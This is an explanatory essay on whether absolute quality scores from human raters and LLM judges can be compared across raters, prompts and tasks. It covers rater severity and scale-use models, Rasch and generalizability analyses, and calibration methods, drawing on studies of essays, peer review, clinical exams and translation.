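# Are absolute quality ratings comparable across prompts, raters and tasks?

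## What a single quality score assumes

An absolute quality rating is a number that a rater gives to one response on its own, such as 7 out of 10 for a summary or 640 out of 1,000 for an essay. Schools and scientific conferences relied on such ratings long before language models existed. Developers of those models now collect ratings in bulk and use them to compare systems by their averages, set pass marks, filter training data and reward models during training. In doing so, they usually assume that a 7 means about the same thing no matter who gave it, what the response was answering or when it was rated.

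A rater is any source of scores, human or machine. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to rate responses. A prompt is a single request, and a task is a kind of work, such as summarization or coding, that includes many prompts. The main alternative to an absolute rating is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried both methods on the same judge, a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. The judge scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100, and separately it compared 7,000 pairs of them directly, with ties allowed. The absolute scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, since the judge used only about 20 distinct numbers on its 100-point scale. The direct comparisons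 tied on 3.9%. Picking the response with the higher absolute score captured 21.1% of the gain that a perfect choice would have had over a random one, and picking the winner of the direct comparison captured 61.2%. (Some 500 easy control pairs flatter both figures.)

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that when models scored texts for social-science research, absolute prompting tended to work better than pairwise comparison and cost less. Each score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which gives a finer scale than a single rating from the model.

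A comparison also doesn't show how good either answer is. The winner may be a poor answer that beat a worse one, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students as uses that need a calibrated absolute judgement. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* points out that standard preference datasets are disconnected across prompts, because each comparison depends on an instruction that both texts share. Collecting pairs alone therefore doesn't show whether answers to one prompt are better than answers to another.

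### The score as a sum

The simplest model of an absolute rating adds up the things that move it:

$$S = q + b_{\text{rater}} + d_{\text{prompt}} + c_{\text{context}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response. The rater's offset $b$ is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. The prompt's offset $d$ is how much higher or lower scores run on that prompt for responses of equal quality. The context term $c$ is the effect of the circumstances of the rating, such as the examples the rater had just read, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose a response of quality 6 goes to a rater who adds 1 point, on a prompt that lowers scores by half a point, just after a run of weak answers that raises its score by half a point. Even with no noise, it gets a 7.

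Several fields use versions of this sum. Educational testing has the many-facet Rasch model. *Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework for checking automatic graders, fits one effect for each grader and one for each test item. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) add the state of an AI agent in a given week, the severity of the human reviewer, and noise.

The prompt term is the hardest to identify. Scores on a prompt may be low because the prompt is hard and the answers really are worse, in which case the difference belongs in $q$. Or the rater may mark down answers to that kind of prompt, in which case it belongs in $d$. In Landesberg's main sample of 5,000 prompts, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels, so the differences in the judge's scores at least partly reflected something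 other than the judge. But these figures don't show how much of the difference was in quality, because the reference labels may have prompt offsets of their own.

Raters also differ in spread, meaning how much of the scale they use for a given range of quality. A multiplier takes care of that:

$$S = a_{\text{rater}}\, q + b_{\text{rater}} + d_{\text{prompt}} + c_{\text{context}} + \varepsilon$$

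If a rater's score is quality multiplied by $a$, plus a constant, then a rater with $a = 0.5$ turns a quality difference of 4 into a score difference of 2. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) describes this linear form as the usual assumption in work on miscalibrated reviewers.

Both kinds of difference appear among LLM judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score the same 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, a range of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between .47 and .56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change its correlation, so two judges with similar correlations can differ in their average scores by a fifth of the scale.

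The multiplier is less predictable. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English school essays with two trained human raters each. On two sets, all 11 judges tested became harsher relative to the humans as the essays got better. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern.

A rater's offset sometimes varies. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models judge the same outputs on 55 programming tasks in eight languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o rated the outputs 35.63 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English and 11.25 points lower in Spanish. The sum therefore also needs a term that depends on the rater and the language jointly, which statisticians call an interaction.

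### When equal scores mean equal quality

Psychologists have a name for the property that all these terms threaten. A test has measurement invariance when people with the same level of a trait get the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take over a definition that Meredith published in 1993 and ask whether tests built for humans meet it when language models sit them. For ratings, with $F$ as the distribution of scores, the condition becomes

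$$F(S \mid q, \text{rater}, \text{prompt}, \text{context}) = F(S \mid q).$$

Using a single quality score means assuming that equally good responses are equally likely to get any given score, regardless of the rater, prompt or context. If that holds, and expected scores rise with quality, then responses with equal expected scores are equally good. Two responses that each receive a 7 can still differ in quality because individual ratings are noisy.

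Weaker conditions are enough for some purposes. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, explain the usual hierarchy of conditions for questionnaires. If the multipliers match across groups, researchers can compare covariances and regression slopes. To compare averages, they need matching offsets as well. By the same logic, two raters with equal multipliers agree on how far apart two answers are, but they also need equal offsets to agree on how good either one is.

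Exact invariance is a strict requirement. Cieciuch and colleagues studied a questionnaire on 19 human values in eight countries. An earlier exact test had found matching offsets and multipliers for only 10 of the values, but all 19 passed their own test, which tolerates small differences. Two raters' scores are probably comparable enough if their scales differ by much less than the quality difference someone wants to detect. A discrepancy of 0.1 points matters little when two systems differ by 2 points, but it can outweigh a difference of 0.05.

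### Which differences cancel

Suppose that systems A and B answer the same $n$ prompts and that one rater scores everything in the same context. Under the additive model, their scores on prompt $x$ are

$$S_{Ax} = q_{Ax} + b + d_x + c + \varepsilon_{Ax}, \qquad S_{Bx} = q_{Bx} + b + d_x + c + \varepsilon_{Bx}.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$S_{Ax} - S_{Bx} = (q_{Ax} - q_{Bx}) + (\varepsilon_{Ax} - \varepsilon_{Bx}).$$

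The severity of the rater has gone, and so has the prompt's offset. Averaging over the prompts gives

$$\bar S_A - \bar S_B = (\bar q_A - \bar q_B) + (\bar\varepsilon_A - \bar\varepsilon_B),$$

and the noise shrinks as $n$ grows. The rater may even change from prompt to prompt, as long as whoever scores A's answer to a prompt also scores B's. Context is more delicate. If the rater always reads B's answer straight after A's, the order affects only B's score and stays in the difference.

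If all the prompts share a multiplier, the difference becomes $a(\bar q_A - \bar q_B)$, which has the right sign but the wrong size, so a half-point lead from one rater may not equal a half-point lead from another. A multiplier that varies by prompt can reverse the ranking. Suppose A beats B by 2 on one prompt and loses by 1 on another, a true average lead of 0.5. If the rater's multiplier is 0.5 on the prompt A wins and 2 on the one it loses, the score differences are +1 and −2, and B comes out ahead by 0.5 on average. Interactions don't cancel either. A judge that favors A's style for reasons unrelated to quality raises only A's scores.

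Ranking several answers to one prompt requires even weaker assumptions, since multiplying their scores by any positive number doesn't change their order. For the same reason, an overall measure of agreement can mislead someone who wants a judge to choose between answers. Landesberg's judge correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole sample but only 0.27 within prompts, and only within-prompt agreement helps with that choice.

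Generalizability theory, a method for splitting the variance of scores by source, makes a related distinction between relative decisions, which compare people, and absolute decisions, such as pass or fail. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, applied it to ratings of creativity exercises by three untrained raters. When the exercise was to imagine the consequences of a strange event, overall differences between the raters accounted for 56.9% of the variance, and differences between the participants for 11.0%. If the same raters score everyone, these overall rater differences don't affect the ranking, but they can greatly affect whether someone reaches a fixed mark.

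Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays allow a similar calculation for LLM judges. When one judge scores each essay on a prompt once and the scores are used to rank the essays, the error comes from the judge's quirks about particular essays (14.3% of the total variance) and random variation between repeated scorings (7.8%), for a total of 22.1%. If the score is used as an absolute rating, the judge's general severity (16.7%) and its severity on that prompt (1.0%) also count as error, which brings the total to 39.8%.

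What has to match therefore depends on the use:

| Use of the scores | What has to be comparable | What may differ without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers to one prompt | The same rater or set of raters for every answer, in the same context | Severity, the prompt's offset, any positive multiplier |
| Comparing the averages of two systems | The same prompts for both, the same rater for both answers to each prompt, a steady multiplier across prompts | Severity and the prompts' offsets |
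| Applying a pass mark | The rater's level near the mark, on every prompt where the mark applies, against the standard that defined it | Errors too far from the mark to change a decision |
| Tracking scores over time | Severity, judge version and mix of prompts, or a reliable correction for changes in them | An offset that stays constant throughout |
| Comparing tasks | Offset and multiplier on both tasks, and a common meaning of quality | An offset that is the same on both tasks |

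A constant offset in a judge's scores does visible harm when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of the essays in Sunkavalli's study passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-scored essays cut that share to 10%, but another 16% then passed on the adjusted score and failed on the human score. The human scores came from platforms that correct practice essays and also contain errors, so the judge's errors don't account for all of the remaining disagreement.

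Checklist scores can also have an offset. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten required points each. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so its scores were too high by about half a point per answer. With the same pass mark, more answers pass on the judge's scores than on the correct scores.

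For scores over time, the main danger is a change of rater that looks like a change in the system. Let $s_r$ be the share of a batch that rater $r$ scores. Zhang and Esposito show that the change in the raw average between two batches is

$$\Delta \bar S = \Delta q + \sum_r \Delta s_r\, b_r + \text{noise}.$$

Their data come from an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored its recordings from March to August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second, who was 0.79 standard deviations more severe, joined and took about half of each batch. By the formula, that change alone lowered the averages by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The raw trend flattened, but after adjusting for severity, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. They could make this adjustment because both reviewers scored parts of the same batches.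 It also assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant and that neither got harder recordings than the other.

Comparing scores across tasks requires the strongest assumptions of any use in the table. Summaries and computer programs share no prompts, so subtracting scores cannot remove a task's own offset. Using the same rater helps only if that rater is equally severe on both tasks. Even then, someone has to define what it means for a summary to be as good as a program.

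### Four scores that fit more than one story

A score records only the sum of these terms, and scores alone may not be enough to separate them. Suppose a lenient rater gives two answers to prompt E a 9 and a 7, and a strict rater gives two answers to prompt H a 4 and a 2. If we ignore noise, context and prompt offsets, each row below reproduces the four scores exactly.

| Lenient rater's offset | Strict rater's offset | Qualities on E | Qualities on H | Raters' gap on a shared item |
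|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 8 and 6 | 5 and 3 | 2 |
| +2.5 | −2.5 | 6.5 and 4.5 | 6.5 and 4.5 | 5 |
| +4 | −4 | 5 and 3 | 8 and 6 | 8 |

With offsets of +1 and −1, the answers to E are better. With +2.5 and −2.5, the two pairs are equally good, and with +4 and −4, the answers to H are better. More answers of the same kind would not settle which pair is better, because each rater's scores would still only measure differences between answers to that rater's own prompt.

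Having both raters score the same response helps, because the gap between their scores equals the difference between their offsets. If the response has quality 5, offsets of +1 and −1 produce scores of 6 and 4, a gap of 2. Offsets of +2.5 and −2.5 produce scores of 7.5 and 2.5, a gap of 5. The quality cancels out of the gap, so nobody needs to know it in advance. This is why evaluators use calibration items, which are fixed responses that several raters score so that their scales become comparable.

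A shared item does not determine the overall level of quality or the prompt offsets. Adding 1 to every quality and subtracting 1 from both rater offsets changes no score, so the table's rule that the two offsets sum to zero is only a convention. For the same reason, Mahmood and colleagues note that if every judge marked Swahili down by 5 points, their method, which needs no human labels, would not correct the error. Only an outside standard, such as human labels, can set the level. Even once the gap between the raters is known, any remaining difference between E and H could come from quality or from the prompts.

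If raters can stretch the scale as well as shift it, each rater has two unknowns, and one shared item cannot show whether a gap between two raters comes from a shift or a stretch. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) proves that with linear scales and no noise, recovering the true qualities requires reviewers to be linked by pairs of shared items. Real scores have noise, so in practice reviewers need more shared items than that.

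With only one judge, there is no second set of verdicts to link to the first. In Zhu's study, a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient therefore reflected the answers and the checklist, not the judge's reliability. Learning about the judge requires correct labels, a second judge or a second wording of the instructions.

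Scores from unlinked raters can still carry some information. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who are each randomly assigned a different one of two items to score. Each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way that preserves order. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. If the strict reviewer gets it, they are 0.7 and 0.3, and the worse item has the higher score. The gap between the scores is wider when the better item has the higher score. Wang and Shah prove that a rule which picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap always beats a coin toss. In this example, one version of their rule is right about 54% of the time. The advantage is very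 small, and it depends on the random assignment.

### Uneven steps on the scale

When a rater picks from ordered categories, the scores are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the difference in quality between them may not be the same as the difference between an 8 and a 9. So far we have treated scores as quantities, which assumes that these differences are equal.

An average depends on how much quality each step of the scale covers. If system A gets two 3s on a five-point scale and system B gets a 1 and a 4, A leads by 3 to 2.5. But if the step from 3 to 4 covers three times as much quality as each of the other steps, the categories stand for 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and B leads by 3.5 to 3 with the same ratings. Averages are also distorted at the ends of the scale. On a ten-point scale, a lenient rater who usually adds a point cannot add one to a response that already deserves a 10, so it gets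 the same score as a response that deserves a 9. Subtracting a point corrects this rater's other scores, but here it would put both responses at 9.

The best evidence on how uneven the steps are in practice comes from surveys of wellbeing. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, used four methods on about 1,270 British adults. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later gave their actual height. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that the whole scale amounts to a single jump, the estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. The methods gave different results for which steps were wide. Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the regressions from 72 published papers. About 20% of the results could change sign under spacing no more uneven than people plausibly use, and about 60% could under any spacing that kept the categories in order. The relative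 sizes of effects were much more sensitive to spacing than their signs. This evidence comes from people rating their own lives, and LLM judges may space their categories quite differently.

Their analysis also gives a check that applies directly to quality scores. It compares the share of each system's responses that score 2 or more, 3 or more, and so on up the scale. If one system leads or ties at every step, no spacing can put the other ahead on average. In the example, A leads at 2 and 3 but B leads at 4, so the winner depends on the spacing. Z-scores within each rater and linear equating formulas don't remove that dependence, because they shift and stretch the whole scale without changing the relative sizes of its steps.

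## How human raters differ in severity and use of the scale

Physicians were writing about strict and lenient examiners by 1913, and British medical examiners still call them hawks and doves. Testing researchers use a broader term, rater effects, for any rater habit that systematically changes scores.

Severity, the constant offset already described, is the most familiar difference between raters. Central tendency, or centrality, is a preference for the middle of the scale. A rater who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s on a seven-point scale hides differences between responses, and one who favors 1s and 7s exaggerates them.

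Halo can arise whenever a rater scores several criteria. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes how one impression, such as a student's good manner with patients, spreads to the marks for everything else. Halo is hard to detect because good work is often good in several ways at once. Sunkavalli therefore defines it as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the true structure of ability explains. When a rater with a strong halo scores accuracy, coherence and coverage, all three scores reflect more or less the same opinion.

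Drift is a change in a rater's severity or use of the scale over time. It can be mistaken for a change in the quality of the work, as can a change of raters.

### The many-facet Rasch model

We could measure severity by comparing raters' averages if they all scored the same responses, but they usually don't. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied PACES, a UK clinical examination for physicians that is also held abroad. Candidates at the overseas centres often have a lower pass rate, and the UK examiners who travel there are the most experienced. Those examiners would have low averages even if they were no stricter than anyone else.

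The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating quality and severity together. Linacre set it out in a 1989 doctoral thesis, building on the work of Georg Rasch. For two neighboring categories on a rating scale, $k-1$ and $k$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks the higher of two adjacent categories rather than the lower. A value of 0 means that the two are equally likely. The left side and every term on the right are measured in logits.

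- $\theta$ is the quality of the response.
- $\delta$ is the difficulty of the item. An item here is a criterion, such as factual accuracy, or a station in an examination, and $\delta$ is high when it's hard to score well on it.
- $\rho$ is the severity of the rater. A strict rater has a positive value, which lowers the odds of the higher category.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold between category $k-1$ and category $k$. Each step has its own threshold, so the steps don't have to be equally wide.

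Suppose two raters score the same response, and the quality, difficulty and threshold terms sum to zero, so that only severity $\rho$ matters. For a rater with $\rho = -0.5$, the log-odds of the higher category are 0.5, the odds are $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, and the probability is $1.65/2.65 = 0.62$. For a rater with $\rho = +0.5$, the probability is 0.38.

The same two raters on a full scale show how this differs from adding a constant offset. The scale has four categories, 1 to 4, with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, and the item has difficulty 0. A response of quality 0 gets an average of 2.9 from the lenient rater and 2.1 from the strict one. A response of quality 3 gets 3.9 and 3.8. With the raters still one logit apart, the model predicts a smaller gap between their averages near the top of the scale, whereas a constant offset would keep the gap the same.

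The model has no multiplier for spread, but an analyst can give each rater separate thresholds, as *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) does. Widely spaced thresholds indicate centrality, because a response then has to be very good or very bad to get an extreme rating. If a response has quality 1.5 and the other terms are zero, a rater choosing between a 3 and a 4 gives the 4 with probability 0.62 when their top threshold is 1, and 0.18 when it is 3.

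Separate thresholds also allow for a rater who is strict at only one point on the scale, such as the line between fail and pass. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper from April 2026, extends the model to such cases. In a simulation and in real data, this local severity affected who passed.

Fit statistics measure how closely a rater's scores match the model's predictions. For each rating $x$, the fitted model gives an expected score $E$ and a variance $V$, and the squared standardized residual is $(x-E)^2/V$. The outfit statistic is the average of these residuals over a rater's scores. The infit statistic divides the sum of the $(x-E)^2$ by the sum of the $V$, which makes it less sensitive to a few surprising scores on very good or very bad responses. Both should be near 1. In the example above, the lenient rater's expected score for a response of quality 0 is 2.88,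 with a variance of 0.73. A score of 3 would add almost nothing to the outfit sum, but a score of 1 would add 4.8, and a few scores like that would pull the average well above 1.

A high fit statistic points to a rater who is erratic or who reads the criteria differently from everyone else. A low one means that the scores vary less than they should, which can be a sign of halo or centrality. A very strict rater can still fit the model well if they are consistent, and the model can correct for their strictness. It can do little to correct for a rater whose strictness changes from day to day.

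### Connecting raters through shared items

The model can compare raters only if shared items connect them, directly or through other raters. In PACES, two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently. If A examines with B, B with C, and C with D, the model can put all four on one scale, even though A and D never examined together. If E, F, G and H examine only with each other at another centre, the model can estimate how strict they are relative to each other but not relative to the first four. If E later examines with A, all eight are connected.

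One such link is the minimum. Any error in the comparison between A and E carries over to every comparison between the two centres, and errors accumulate along a chain of links. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per response, but warn that repeated ratings don't help link raters if separate groups each rate only their own set of responses.

McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 marks given by 1,259 examiners to 10,145 candidates over nine sittings of the examination, with enough overlap to compare the examiners' severity. Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the variance due to the three main effects, differences in examiner severity for 12%, and differences between stations for 1%. Adjusting the marks for severity would have changed the result for 4.1% of candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing.

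That effect is modest, partly because each candidate sees ten examiners. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, a later study of the same examination, points out that this dilutes the influence of any one strict or lenient examiner. When a response gets only one rating, nothing dilutes that rater's severity or leniency. McManus and colleagues also suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones, which may be easier to justify to candidates than adjusting their marks statistically.

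Differences in raters' severity can affect scores more than differences in students' ability. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of a communication skills exam in which severity accounted for 44% of the variability in scores and students' ability for 10.3%.

### Splitting the variance

The Rasch model estimates how strict each rater is. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is used to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from raters as a whole, and how much adding raters would improve the scores' reliability.

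The cleanest data come from a crossed design, in which every rater scores every response. For *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, for example, ten physicians went through the same two simulated scenarios, and two raters scored each performance. In a test of AI systems, each system $s$ would respond to each task $t$, and each rater $r$ would score all the responses. Every score then breaks down into

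$$X_{str} = \mu + s + t + r + (st) + (sr) + (tr) + (str, e).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $s$, $t$ and $r$ are the general effects of the system, the task and the rater. The terms in brackets are interactions. A system may be unusually good at one task ($st$), a rater may favor one system ($sr$), and a rater may be stricter on one task than on others ($tr$). The last term combines the three-way interaction with random noise, which can't be separated with only one rating per combination. If these effects are independent, the variance of the scores is the sum of seven variances, and the crossed design makes it possible to estimate each one.

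The estimates then predict the error for designs that nobody has tried yet. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the error variance of a system's average, taken as an absolute level, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_{st}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{sr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tr} + \sigma^2_{str,e}}{n_t\, n_r}.$$

Adding raters shrinks the second and third parts but not the first. If systems do well on some tasks and badly on others, money is better spent on more tasks than on a tenth rater. The terms $\sigma^2_t$, $\sigma^2_r$ and $\sigma^2_{tr}$ drop out when the systems being ranked share all their tasks and raters.

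In the creativity study by Hass and colleagues, the raters' general level accounted for 26.6% of the variance when people listed unusual uses for an object, less than half its share in the exercise on strange events. The unexplained variance was nearly the same in both exercises, at 14.1% and 14.2%. Severity's share of the variance can therefore double from one exercise to another in the same study. But the study had only three raters, so a single unusual one can change these figures a lot.

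Peer review offers an estimate from many more raters. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to about 6,000 scores that 1,474 reviewers gave to 1,678 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers used a ten-point scale. The model splits each score into a part that all reviewers of a paper share, an offset for the reviewer, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper:

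$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

The estimated variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for reviewer offsets and 1.27 for individual opinion. The offsets have a standard deviation of about half a point and account for 9% of the total variance. Individual opinion accounts for 46%, about the same as shared quality.

These three numbers are enough to predict the gain from more reviewers. Different papers had different reviewers, so the offsets count as error even in a ranking. With $n$ reviewers per paper, the share of variance in the average score that reflects shared quality is

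$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + (0.24 + 1.27)/n}.$$

| Reviewers per paper | Raw scores | After a perfect correction of offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Removing every offset would help about as much as having 19% more reviewers, and going from three reviewers to six would help much more. Correcting for severity is easy and worthwhile here, but it leaves most of the disagreement. It would have helped far more with the creativity ratings.

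The table is probably too optimistic. In 2014 the conference sent 10% of its papers to two independent committees, and the average calibrated scores from the two correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply a correlation of 0.75 between averages of three reviewers, and each paper had at least three per committee. They consider 0.55 consistent with the 0.50 their variances imply, but 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. The observed correlation may be lower than 0.75 because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved closer together, which the model would count as shared quality.

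An interaction between rater and item can also be large and systematic. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in NeurIPS 2022 to rate the quality of reviews on a seven-point scale. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their own paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after controls for review length and quality. A single severity value cannot describe such a rater, because their severity depends on what the review recommended.

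### Calibration questions

All these estimates have to separate the rater's effect on the score from the effect of the thing rated. Another approach is to ask many people a question whose right answer is known to be the same for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* with 3,358 American online workers, after excluding many others whose answers failed quality checks.

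Each person answered 18 calibration questions on a slider from 0 to 100. Nine were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine asked how high a described situation, such as having a good or bad memory, should rate. Everyone saw the same images and descriptions, so differences in the answers should come from how people use the scale, plus noise.

When the researchers plotted the average answers of one group against those of another, the points fell close to a straight line. They therefore described each person $i$ with two numbers, a shifter $\alpha_i$ and a stretcher $\beta_i$:

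$$r_i = 59.9 + \alpha_i + \beta_i\,(w - 59.9) + \text{error}.$$

Here $w$ is the average answer the whole population would give for the same thing. The center of 59.9 comes from the data and is the point at which the shifter (leniency, in the terms used above) and the stretcher (spread) are uncorrelated.

The shifter and the stretcher both varied a lot. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.87 points, and 95% of stretchers fell between 0.4 and 1.6. If people on average rate two things 40 and 80, someone with a stretcher of 0.4 and a shifter of 0 would rate them about 52 and 68, while someone with a stretcher of 1.6 and the same shifter would rate them about 28 and 92. The same difference in quality would be 16 points for the first person and 64 for the second. Age, income, education and other background variables explained only 7% of the variance in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher,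 so correcting by demographic group wouldn't help much.

In a second survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. Depending on the part of the scale, 56% to 60% of the variance in scale use was common across topics, and the rest was specific to the topic. The common share rose to 76% among 42 topics that used written descriptions of people's lives. A rater's offset on one kind of material is therefore a decent guide to the offset on similar material and a weaker guide to the offset on other material.

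The second survey also repeated the original 18 questions for 2,472 people, with a median gap of seven weeks. How much people spread out their answers (the stretcher) was more stable than their general level (the shifter). Over the gap, 88.5% of the variance in the stretcher persisted, compared with 55.4% for the shifter. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, a severity estimate from two months ago is partly out of date.

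There is good evidence that the adjustment corrects for real differences in how respondents use the scale. Respondents rated their own height from 0 to 100 and separately gave it in feet and inches. The standardized regression coefficient, which would be 1 if the ratings tracked true height perfectly, rose from 0.49 before the adjustment to 0.85 after it. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

The method works much better for groups than for individuals. A single answer contains random error with a standard deviation of about 16 points, twice that of the shifter. Even with 18 questions, the typical standard error of one person's estimated shifter was 4.1 points, and that of the stretcher was 0.27. Undoing the stretch requires dividing by the estimated stretcher, which produces absurd values when the estimate is close to zero. Benjamin and colleagues therefore adjust averages and correlations,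 not individual answers. Correcting individual quality scores with a handful of calibration items has the same problem.

Unlike the circles, the written descriptions also leave out details that people may fill in from their own lives, so they may not all be rating the same thing. People's average answers to the written questions correlated at 0.39 with their average ratings of their own lives, compared with 0.12 for the visual questions. That may be because people filled in the missing details this way, or because the written questions are closer in subject to the questions about their own lives.

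### Annotators who scored the same translations

Ratings of machine translation are much closer to ratings of chatbots. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems using human scores from 0 to 100. In 2022 its organizers added calibration sets for six language pairs. For each pair, between 8 and 17 annotators scored the same 100 or so segments, in the same order and with the same surrounding text, before moving on to other work. Knowles and Lo (2024) analyzed the results in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*.

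The annotators used the scale in very different ways. One English-to-Japanese annotator never scored below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another scored 53 segments between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, with almost nothing in between. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave every segment a score from 83 to 87.

The clusters mostly followed the slider's tick marks. The slider had seven marks, and annotators who used only a few values tended to stay near those marks or halfway between them. In earlier years it had five marks, and the clusters sat at those five. Some annotators treated the slider as a continuous scale and others treated it as a list of categories, and the instructions allowed both. WMT's usual correction, the z-score, can't convert one kind of rating into the other.

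Annotators also disagreed about which translations were better. Rank correlation, which ignores differences in severity and spread, was 0.48 between the typical pair of annotators for English to Czech, 0.25 for English to Japanese and 0.14 for English to Chinese. Some pairs had correlations near zero. Part of this disagreement comes from scale use, because annotators who use five values produce many ties and lose most of the order. But the pattern resembles the one at NeurIPS, where individual opinion outweighed the offsets.

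Knowles and Lo compared the distributions visually and concluded that annotators kept roughly the same range, shape and clustering in their later work. This fits the well-being survey, where the stretcher also persisted, although their WMT comparison is less formal and doesn't quantify how much severity changed.

### Rasch models for AI labels

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI released from its research on using human feedback to train summarization models. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including various models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

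When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate. Weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Many raters gave mostly 7s, which tends to lower kappa. The model identified three raters as consistently lenient and three as mostly severe. One of the severe raters also had a strong central tendency, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out that rater for closer examination. These results about individual raters are more useful to someone managing annotators than a low agreement figure, because they show whom to talk to and about what.

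The Rasch adjustment also changed the ranking of the systems. The model with the highest raw average was T5, which was trained on examples. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. The paper concludes that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

I would not put much weight on the new ranking, and neither the design nor the method gives a reason to.

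Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article, so a strict rater lowered every system's average by about the same amount, and severity should largely cancel out when the raw averages are compared. The researchers also fitted the statistical model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a joint version that included the systems. Each fit needs its own convention for where zero lies, and the paper describes no anchor linking them. A simpler statistical model with no rater terms also produced part of the change, moving one of the two feedback-trained models into second place among the models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept.

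### What training achieves and what it leaves

Testing companies use large pools of experienced raters, whom they train and check against a common scoring guide. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in such pools. AI developers often hire smaller groups of crowd workers or experts for short projects and train them less, so a few unusual raters can affect the labels more.

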